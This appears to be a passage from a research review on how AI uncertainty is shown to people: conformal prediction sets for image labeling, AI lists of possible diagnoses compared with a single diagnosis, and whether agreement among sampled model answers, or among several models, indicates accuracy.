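Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave people a much longer list of possible labels, 1,000 in all. They divided 600 participants among four displays: no help, the model's top label, a top-10 list, and a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. Everyone could also search the full list of labels. Each person labeled four ordinary images and 12 that the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost.

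On ordinary images, people generally did worse with conformal sets than with top-k lists, except when the sets were short. On images that were hard for the model but had fairly short sets of about eight labels, people were 74.2% accurate with the sets and 64.5% accurate with top-10 lists, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. On hard images with sets of about 51 labels, people were 52.8% accurate with the sets.

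The corrupted images gave a more mixed result than a simple win for sets:

| Corrupted images | No help | Top label | Top-10 list | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with sets of about 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, with sets of about 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy corrupted images, all three displays always contained the right label. People were most accurate when it was the only label they saw and least accurate when they had to find it in a set.

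On hard images, people did better with the sets than with the lists because the sets still contained the right label about 90% of the time. The top-10 lists contained it for 60% of the images with shorter sets and 20% of those with longer sets. But when the sets held about 91 labels, they didn't help people, and the top-k lists made people do worse than they did with no help.

Across all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top-10 list and 66% with sets, so having help mattered far more than the kind of help.

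### What could explain the different results

The most important difference is probably the length of the sets. With 10 or 20 labels, Cresswell and colleagues could build sets that were shorter than the competing lists but had about the same coverage. With 1,000 labels, a set sometimes needed dozens of options to keep 95% coverage, which took time to read and showed the user more wrong answers. When people with conformal sets got ordinary images wrong, the correct label was on their screen 60% of the time.

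The studies also differed in whether they displayed the model's confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues showed the scores beside the top-k labels but not beside the labels in the sets, so the top-k groups had information that the people with sets lacked. On easy images, people may have used the scores to decide which label to pick. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the scores from everyone.

Zhang and colleagues balanced easy and hard images, and shorter and longer sets, so that they could study each type. In the pool of ordinary images they drew from, more than half of the sets had at most one label. Their averages are therefore weak evidence of how useful sets would be in everyday labeling, where long sets would be less common.

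People can also use the same set in quite different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe several, partly from what Zhang's participants reported:

- Some people form their own view and then check whether the set contains it. This is a decent test with a short set. A set of 91 labels will also contain many wrong guesses, so finding a guess there provides little reassurance.
- Others use the set to narrow down what they consider. This helps most when they have no idea what they are looking at, as with a badly blurred photograph.
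- A cautious person may treat every label in the set as possible and choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. A hiker whose mushroom app shows one edible species and one poisonous one can leave the mushroom alone without deciding which it is.

Participants in labeling experiments have to name the object, so accuracy scores don't measure the value of this third use. The sets may also provide hints. On the hard corrupted images, people's answers were slightly closer in meaning to the right label when the sets were longer.

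These strategies are consistent with the results, but neither experiment assigned people to use a particular one. A set doesn't show which of its labels is more likely, so there is no single best way to use it without more information.

### Not letting people leave the set

In both experiments, people could choose a label outside the set. A stricter design requires them to pick from the set. If the set contains the right label, this keeps them from choosing a wrong one outside it, but if the right label is missing, they are certain to be wrong.

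Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices sorting noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and bicycles. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model 84.8%. One version of the system let people choose only from the set. Another encouraged them to use the set but added an "Other" option that opened the remaining labels. If a set was empty, both versions offered all 16. People did better when restricted to the set, at every error rate where the system was competitive.

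Suppose that 90 of 100 sets contain the right label and ten don't. Free choice lets people pick a label outside the set, so they might get three of those ten right. But if they also pick a wrong label outside four of the other 90 sets, when they would have picked the right one inside, they end up with one fewer right answer overall. Free choice helps only people who can tell when a set lacks the right label, which is hard to do.

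In the experiment, people who were free to answer outside the set found a right answer there less often than they missed one inside it. This only partly supports the explanation, because some misses came from people who picked a wrong label from the set, and restricting them to the set wouldn't have corrected them.

The researchers also looked for the error rate, α, at which people did best, since a lower α gives better coverage but longer sets. Testing every possible value on people would take a very large number of trials, so the researchers assumed that anyone who picks the right label from a long set would also pick it from a shorter set that still contains it. This let them use one response in place of responses to many other sets. Their data fit a weaker form of this assumption, because on all but the easiest images, people were more accurate on average with shorter sets that contained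 the right label.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the idea to a game about fighting a wildfire. Each turn, the player put out one burning square on a 10-by-10 grid, while the fire spread at random from the others. An AI agent scored every burning square, and the system let the player choose only among squares that scored close to the best one. The researchers looked for the cutoff that led to the best results in the game. Unlike conformal prediction, this method can't guarantee that the set includes the right move, because nobody knows the single right move in each turn.

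Each of 1,600 people played ten games. People playing with the best cutoff did 29.65% better than people who chose from all the burning squares, and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. The score was roughly the number of squares that caught fire, so letting the AI play alone would have achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement over unaided people. The remaining gain is small but unlikely to be chance, which suggests that people can add something even to an AI that is far better at the game than they are.

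The wildfire experiment shows that limiting people to a shortlist can be better than giving them no help. It didn't test whether limiting them works better than advice, because no group saw the same shortlist and was free to ignore it. The evidence for that comes from the experiment with photographs.

### Accuracy, agency and harm

Restricting users to the set weakens the claim that their choice is their own. When the set has only one label, the user can only confirm the AI's answer. With a longer set, a user who knows the right answer still can't give it if the set leaves it out. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to automatic controls that stop pilots from taking certain actions. But those controls are meant to block dangerous actions, while a prediction set will sometimes block the correct answer, at a rate the designer has chosen.

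In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use the term counterfactual harm for cases where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Average accuracy can hide these cases. If someone would correctly label 76 of 100 photographs alone and 85 with help, the system may have corrected nine mistakes and caused none, or corrected 19 and caused ten. The researchers developed a way to keep the frequency of harm below a limit that the user sets, and found a trade-off between limiting harm and improving accuracy.

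*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of how sharp that trade-off can be. Its probabilities are the same as those for photograph C, so the three labels can again be buzzard (0.40), red kite (0.35) and osprey (0.25). The imagined user never confuses a red kite with an osprey but mistakes either one for a buzzard 40% of the time. The user is only guessing when the bird is a buzzard.

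If the user can choose among all three birds, they are right 49% of the time. The best possible set is red kite and osprey, which leaves out buzzard, the model's most likely label. With this set, the user correctly identifies every red kite and osprey and is right 60% of the time. The usual conformal rules can't produce this set because they add labels from most to least probable.

But the user is now wrong about every buzzard, including the third of buzzards they would otherwise have named correctly, which make up about 13% of all cases (0.40 × ⅓). A designer who looked only at accuracy would still choose this set because it is best on average, even though it is bad for anyone who cares about buzzards.

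How much this matters depends on what information people have that the model lacks. The photograph experiment favored confinement, because participants had only the image to go on and the model was better than they were. A birdwatcher who heard the bird call, or a doctor who has talked to the patient, has better grounds for rejecting the whole set. Hullman and colleagues argue that organizations often keep experts involved because they expect them to have this kind of information, though few organizations have good ways to check. Without evidence that people rarely have such information, confinement is hard to justify for important decisions. For sorting thousands of photographs, where a single mistake does little harm, the gain in accuracy may well justify it.

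### Alternatives to confinement

Recent work tries to keep the benefits of a set without forcing people to use it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies how a system could learn when to show someone a prediction set and when to withhold it. It reuses the free-choice data from the photograph experiment, along with answers from a separate study in which people had no help, so the method assumes that the two groups are comparable. Withholding the set would have made sense for the hard corrupted images in Zhang's experiment that had sets of about 91 labels, since people did just as well on them without help.

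Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the person propose a set of answers first. A birdwatcher might propose "buzzard or osprey", and the AI could then drop the osprey and add the red kite. The system uses one threshold for labels the person proposed and another for labels they didn't. The designer chooses how often the AI may drop a right answer and how often it may fail to add one the person missed.

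Suppose a birdwatcher's proposals contain the right species 80% of the time. If the AI removes the right species in at most 5% of those cases, and adds it in at least 60% of the cases where the birdwatcher missed it, the final set will contain it at least 88% of the time. In tests on images, medical questions and numerical predictions, the combined sets contained the right answer more often, were smaller, or both, compared with sets from the person or the AI alone. The tests did not measure whether the sets helped people make better decisions.

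A follow-up, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), extends this to conversations and lets users define what counts as harm. A cautious user might count it as harm whenever the AI leaves out a right answer they have mentioned at any point, while a more relaxed user might count it only if they had proposed that answer in two consecutive rounds.

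In a conversation, the AI's set in one round can change what the person proposes in the next, so past cases are no longer a reliable guide. The system instead adjusts its thresholds after each problem. It kept errors near the chosen limits in simulated medical conversations and in an experiment with crowdworkers on picture puzzles. Tightening or loosening the limits also changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. But the system needs the right answer after each problem, and a doctor may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right.

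## Lists of possible diagnoses compared with a single diagnosis

Prediction sets work when someone can list every possible answer in advance. That is rarely practical in diagnosis, because a patient may have any of thousands of conditions, or two at once. But doctors worked with lists of possible diagnoses long before AI could supply them, and several trials have tested the effect of lists supplied by AI. Most of these trials compare an AI list with no AI help. Very few compare it with a single AI diagnosis, which is the comparison a designer needs when choosing between the two.

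### Why doctors work with lists

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first, or the process of drawing up that list. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 50-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. A doctor will probably suspect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but a tear in the aorta or a blood clot in the lungs can cause similar pain. If tests rule out the heart problem, a doctor who already has the other two in mind can change plans quickly.

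The list also guards against premature closure, which means settling on the first plausible explanation and no longer looking for others. The doctor doesn't have to choose just one answer, as someone labeling a photograph does, and can treat the first condition on the list while testing for the third, perhaps because the third could kill the patient within hours.

### Omission and commission errors

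An AI-generated list that contains the right diagnosis doesn't help if the doctor rejects that diagnosis. Rejecting a correct AI suggestion is called an omission error, and accepting a wrong one is called a commission error. Both can also happen with a single suggestion, but a list is more likely to include the right diagnosis and usually includes more wrong ones. If a patient has one disease and the AI lists ten, at least nine are wrong.

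*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that measured both errors and predates today's chatbots. The AI system questioned patients before they saw a doctor, wrote up the history and suggested ten diagnoses. At a Japanese university hospital, 22 physicians read 16 of these histories, all from real patients. They had two minutes for each and could write down up to three diagnoses. Only half of the physicians also saw the AI's list of diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the lists contained the right diagnosis.

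| Cases | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| List contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List did not contain it | 30.7% | 38.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and in a trial this small the list's true overall effect could be anything from about 10 points worse to 12 points better. Still, the physicians with the list gave about ten more right answers on the cases where it could help and seven fewer on the rest, which shows how a list's benefits and harms can nearly offset each other in the average.

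Whether a list helps depends on its coverage, meaning how often it contains the right diagnosis. If the two effects in the table are real, a list would do more good than harm once coverage reached a little over 40%, and at 80% it would raise accuracy by about 7 points. *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* (Harada, Tomiyama and colleagues, 2023) later tested the same kind of system on 103 patients and found coverage of 46%, barely above that point. Adding the lists from two other programs raised coverage to 65%, but the combined list could have 30 entries. Cutting it to ten lowered coverage to 52%. No doctors used these longer lists, so it isn't clear how often they would have spotted the extra right answers among the extra wrong ones.

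In the 2021 trial, the omission rate was 15.9%, meaning that physicians left out the right diagnosis in 14 of the 88 answers where the AI's list contained it. Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses more than a quarter of the time. The commission rate, which counted only answers where every diagnosis was both wrong and on the AI's list, was 14.8%. Some of those physicians would have made the same mistake alone, since 55.1% of the diagnoses from the group without the list matched it anyway, compared with 70.2% from the group that saw it. The difference of 15 points is a better estimate of the list's influence. It was largest for the third diagnosis that physicians wrote down and smallest for the first.

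Interns made commission errors in 25.0% of cases and fully trained physicians in 9.4%. Most interns said they looked at the AI's list soon after reading the case, while most other participants made their own diagnoses first. This fits the idea that the list anchors people who haven't yet formed a view, but only three interns saw the list.

### Lists from language models

Newer trials have found larger benefits. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 experienced internists worked on 302 famously hard published cases. For each case, two internists each wrote a list of diagnoses without help. One then revised their own list using internet search and other references, and the other did so using AMIE, a medical language model from Google, along with search if they wished. AMIE worked as a chatbot, and the suggested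 opening prompt was a request for the ten most likely diagnoses, with reasons.

| | Right diagnosis in first place | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after using search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AMIE were clearly more likely than those with search to list the right diagnosis, but hardly more likely to put it first. AMIE seems to have helped them think of the right diagnosis more than recognize it as right. Doctors added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases after using AMIE and in 37 after using search, and dropped it in about a dozen cases in each group. Some of the gain may come from longer lists, which grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6 with AMIE and 6.9 with search.

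The doctors tended to stay close to their original lists, which may be why they did worse than AMIE alone. The researchers note that asking doctors to write a list without help first could have strengthened this anchoring. Showing the AI's list at the start would avoid that, but it might anchor doctors to the AI's list instead.

*Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* (Kim, Wihl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit for beginners. Six trainee radiologists with about six months' experience of reading brain scans named up to three diagnoses per scan. Their answers included the right one 61.4% of the time with an AI search tool and 46.5% with ordinary search. The tool's responses contained an average of between seven and eight diagnoses per case. When the right one was among them, the trainees left it out of their answers 17.9% of the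 time, close to the omission rate in the Japanese trial.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports the biggest effect. Students who asked ChatGPT-4o for five diagnoses, each with an estimated likelihood and a short explanation, got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who had only search engines and other references. However, the study used just three cases, and in one of them accuracy fell after students used ChatGPT. The patient was a 20-year-old woman who had been ill for four months with rheumatoid arthritis, which 73.5% of students diagnosed correctly before using ChatGPT and only 52.9% afterwards. ChatGPT usually put juvenile idiopathic arthritis first, although that disease by definition begins in childhood. One student had chosen it at the start,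 and 38.2% chose it after seeing the list.

When ChatGPT's first suggestion was wrong, the other four almost never included the right diagnosis. Across all three cases, the first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time, and the right diagnosis was among the five 72.5% of the time, a difference of one answer in 102. Two students did better by asking ChatGPT about the age limit for juvenile arthritis and then keeping their original diagnosis. Students became more confident after using ChatGPT, and their confidence no longer indicated who was right.

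These trials give good evidence that doctors and students can do better with a list than without AI, but they can't show that the benefit came from having several options. A single AI diagnosis might have helped as much. Some of the benefit might also have come from the explanations and answers to follow-up questions that AMIE and ChatGPT gave.

### A list against a single diagnosis

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, who all diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI help. The other three each saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses in order of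 likelihood with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

The list did slightly worse than the single diagnosis, but the difference is far too small to show that lists are worse. Step-by-step reasoning more clearly beat both. It gave these radiologists a reason to believe or doubt one diagnosis, which helped them more than seeing four alternatives.

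The list seems to have made radiologists less willing to reject the AI's first choice, although alternatives are supposed to make a bad first answer easier to reject. When both the first choice and its explanation were wrong, 80.0% of the answers in the list group matched that choice, compared with about 30% in each of the other two groups. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the wrong answers in the list group may just have been more tempting. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning.

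Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can narrow a doctor's thinking. They cite research from the 1970s in which people judged the completeness of fault trees, diagrams that show the possible causes of a failure. A list of five diagnoses may look similarly complete, so the doctor doesn't think of a sixth. This is plausible, but the trial didn't measure which alternatives the radiologists considered. A list of two would also have included the right diagnosis as often as the list of five did, because the right diagnosis was first in 13 cases, second in three, and never third, fourth or fifth.

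The formats also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of showing several options. The list gave less reasoning about each diagnosis, and its first choice was less accurate than the single diagnosis. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the list group was about 96% accurate, the reasoning group 94% and the single-diagnosis group 90%. That analysis leaves out cases where GPT-4 was right in only some formats, where the choice of format matters most. The reasoning group still did best in a separate analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. A cleaner test would give every group the same first diagnosis and the same reasoning for it, and show the alternatives to only half of them.

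### When the AI's first choice beats the doctor's

A more basic objection to lists is that if a model is much better at diagnosis than its user, letting the user choose could mostly add mistakes. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

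As with the red kite, showing a list works better than showing only its first item if people pick the right answer often enough when it is there. AMIE's first diagnosis was right 29.2% of the time and its list contained the right one 59.1% of the time, so doctors had to pick correctly in more than 49% of the cases where the list contained the right diagnosis (0.292 divided by 0.591). They put the right diagnosis first in 25.2% of all cases, which means they picked it from the list at most 43% of the time it was there. They would have done slightly better by copying AMIE's first answer. If MAI-DxO offered a list with 95% coverage, doctors would have to pick the right item more than 87% of the time it was there, because MAI-DxO's first choice is already right 83% of the time. The physicians in Microsoft's comparison were right far less often than that on their own, although recognizing a diagnosis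 on a list is easier than thinking of it.

Spitzer and colleagues expect lists to become more suitable as models improve, because following the first item will do less harm. But better models will equally reduce the harm from following a single diagnosis. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

Roemer's students are an exception, since they were right more often than ChatGPT. Their whole advantage came from the case of the young woman with rheumatoid arthritis, which 18 of the 34 students diagnosed correctly after using ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself put the right diagnosis first only six times. On the other two cases, ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. The students did better where the AI had a particular weakness and slightly worse elsewhere, which is a fair trade only if such weaknesses are common.

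Microsoft's result comes from a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish how patients would fare. The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) points out that specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases, and that neither took part in the comparison. Published cases are also tidier than real ones. McDuff and colleagues describe theirs as puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer, and say that no such case summary exists when a patient first arrives.

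Some patients don't fit any familiar pattern. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* tested two models on 90 people, half of whom had waited more than seven and a half years for a diagnosis. The models named the right disease for 13.3% and 10.0% of patients, and gave a helpful differential for 23.3% and 16.7%. For patients like these, the first answer is usually wrong, and a list is more useful as a set of leads to investigate. Even so, the better model helped with at most 37% of the patients.

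Doctors may also know things that the AI doesn't. In the brain scan study, trainees gave the AI tool inaccurate information in 9.2% of cases. One trainee left out the age of a patient with an inherited brain disease, which made the tool's suggestions misleading. A doctor who notices that the first diagnosis doesn't fit the patient's age can look further down the list. But the omission distorts the whole list, so correcting the description and asking again would often work better than choosing from it. MAI-DxO reduces this problem, at least in simulation, by asking questions and ordering tests itself.

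Responsibility is the hardest of these points to settle with accuracy figures. McDuff and colleagues say that clinicians must keep ultimate authority over diagnosis and treatment, and responsibility for both. A doctor can't take much responsibility for a diagnosis without knowing what else it might have been. This is a good reason to show alternatives alongside the AI's first choice, as conditions to rule out, though it doesn't justify replacing a better answer with a worse one. The trials scored doctors on naming the disease, so they miss much of this benefit. If a man's chest pain is 85% likely to come from a blocked heart artery, a system that names only that cause will usually be right. But the doctor still needs to know that the other 15% includes a torn aorta, because drugs that dissolve clots can kill a patient who has one.

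## What agreement among a model's answers says about accuracy

The argument that disagreement among answers warns of errors depends on a model's wrong answers differing from one sample to the next. Models do give varying answers to many of the questions they get wrong, but they repeat some mistakes in nearly every sample, and drawing more samples doesn't expose those.

### Majority voting and semantic entropy

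Researchers first used agreement to make models more accurate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples many answers to a question, each with its own written reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer. They expected correct reasoning to reach the same answer more often than faulty reasoning. In one example, a cyclist stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end, so the stops are 25 miles apart. Google's PaLM model answered 40 when it always chose the most likely next word, but two sampled answers were correct. With 40 samples per question, keeping the most common answer raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school math from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on questions where more of the samples agreed.

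Voting works when a program can match answers exactly, as with numbers. For answers in sentences, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. The simplest version of this measure, called semantic entropy, has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten.
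2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Compute −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

| Split of ten answers | Calculation (natural logarithms) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
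| 7–3 | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 0.61 |
| 4–3–3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have a semantic entropy of 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They claim only that it detects arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling, and they say it doesn't help with systematic errors.

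### Why unanimous answers can still be wrong

Suppose a model is asked three kinds of question, and whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. The last two columns show shares of all questions.

| Share of questions | Chance that one sample is right | All three samples right | All three samples wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 | 68.6% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
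| 10% | 0.05 | 0.001% | 8.6% |
| All questions | 0.815 | 69.8% | 9.8% |

A single sample is wrong 18.5% of the time. Three samples agree on about 80% of questions, and 12.3% of those unanimous answers are wrong (9.8 divided by 79.7). When the samples split two to one, the majority answer is wrong 27.9% of the time, so agreement is some evidence of accuracy. It would be much stronger evidence if the model had the same 81.5% chance of being right on every question, because then only 1.2% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

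Taking more samples barely helps. Ten samples almost never agree on questions the model gets right half the time, but they agree as often on its systematic errors as on questions it reliably gets right. Those reliable questions outnumber the systematic errors eight to one, so about 11% of unanimous answers are wrong however many samples the system draws. With three samples, someone who checked only the split answers would miss 63% of the questions where the majority was wrong.

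*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in rough numerical estimates. Each model had a typical error on each question, and its samples varied around that error almost independently. Averaging more samples removes the random variation but not the typical error.

### How often models repeat their mistakes

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all matched it. They compared nine open models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that were the same in every sample. As models improve in this way, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

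Semantic entropy did about as well as guessing on the consistent errors, scoring between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the other errors. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, without selecting errors in this way. The score was only 0.58, because models repeat popular myths consistently.

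On hard science questions, agreement among a model's answers can be nearly useless as a sign of accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) took each model's most common answer to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each.

| Model | Wrong on all questions | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
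| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

Agreement among GPT-4.1's answers was almost no help in judging whether they were right, but when Claude Sonnet's answers agreed, the chance of error fell by nearly half. The Claude figures come from only 48 questions, with ten samples each. Some of the agreement also came from the multiple-choice format, since GPT-4.1 and its smaller version rarely chose option D, regardless of its content. A few questions also seem to have wrong answer keys.

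### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which can make their wrong answers match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, by changing only whether reasoning was on or off. On 500 competition math problems, two wrong answers from the larger version to the same problem matched 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on. Matches were more common with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. This was also true when the analysis included only problems on which both modes made at least two mistakes, in all nine comparisons with enough such problems, so the effect isn't just due to reasoning leaving a different set of problems unsolved.

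Reasoning also made mistakes rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons. Agreement still ranked answers well by how likely they were to be right, though slightly less well than before. For the larger version on the math problems, its score on the same scale as semantic entropy's fell from 0.96 to 0.94. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but each wrong answer is more likely to appear in every sample. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to the samples in which the model seemed more confident, but this did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

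### When different answers are all acceptable

Samples can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Of ten drafts of the note to Tom about his dog, four might suggest keeping the dog indoors, three hiring a trainer and three meeting to talk. All ten could be fine, yet their semantic entropy would be 1.09, the same as for ten answers split 4–3–3 among three contradictory dates.

Even on factual questions, a model's answers can differ without conflicting. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples said 1998 and others said October 1, 1998. The year doesn't imply the day, so their method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a likely error. In biographies, one sample may describe a person's family and the next their career, so the researchers split a biography into single factual claims, wrote questions that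 each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

The same approach would suit advice that contains facts. If one draft to Tom says the town's quiet hours start at ten and another says eleven, at least one is wrong, though both may be polite and usable. Agreement on the advice itself is weak evidence of quality, because trained models tend to repeat the same few ideas.

### Asking several models

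A second model can expose a systematic error if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 90 questions right and ten wrong, and each gives the same answer every time a question is repeated. If they share six of their ten mistakes, they agree on 82 questions and are wrong on six of those, or 7.3%. If they share only one, they agree on 72 questions and are wrong on one, or 1.4%. *CoE* (2026) points out that two models can each be consistent and still contradict each other, which the semantic entropy of either one alone can't reveal.

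Estimates of this overlap differ widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages are higher than the 9.6% partly because they count only questions that both models got wrong.

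Comparing models with random picking can also overstate how related their mistakes are, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by looking at which wrong answers other models chose. Across 38 models, pairs still shared more mistakes than chance would explain. The excess was the same whether the two models' answers to open-ended requests were close in meaning or far apart, so a model that answers such requests differently isn't necessarily a better second opinion.

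More accurate models tend to have more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim and colleagues found this, as did Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it in newer models by asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that level, when one model is wrong, another is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent models:

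effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, the effective number is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so adding models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which limits the effective number to about 2.6. The problem also extends beyond tasks with a few fixed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast events. Earlier research put the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

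More independence among models doesn't always make their vote more accurate. Hossain and colleagues tested a panel of 11 stronger and weaker models with an effective number of 3.8. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, partly because 15 models can cover most of a short list of options. A lawyer who could look up the statute might find the right answer in the set, though a vote would often miss it.

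### What a user can infer

We can draw conclusions from counting answers only if each answer comes from a separate run of the same question. If a model lists five answers in one reply, the earlier answers can influence the later ones, so the differences among them are weak evidence of how reliable the model is.

Agreement shows that the model would probably give the same answer again, not that the answer is true. Three matching answers are weak evidence even of repeatability. By the usual 95% standard, they are compatible with a model that gives this answer only 37% of the time, while ten matching answers rule out anything below about 74%. A user can estimate the chance that the answer is true only by knowing how often the model's unanimous answers to similar questions have been right. That figure was 88% in the worked example, and GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time on hard science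 questions when most of its samples agreed. Agreement between different models is usually stronger evidence than agreement between samples from one, but a user shouldn't count three models as three independent opinions.

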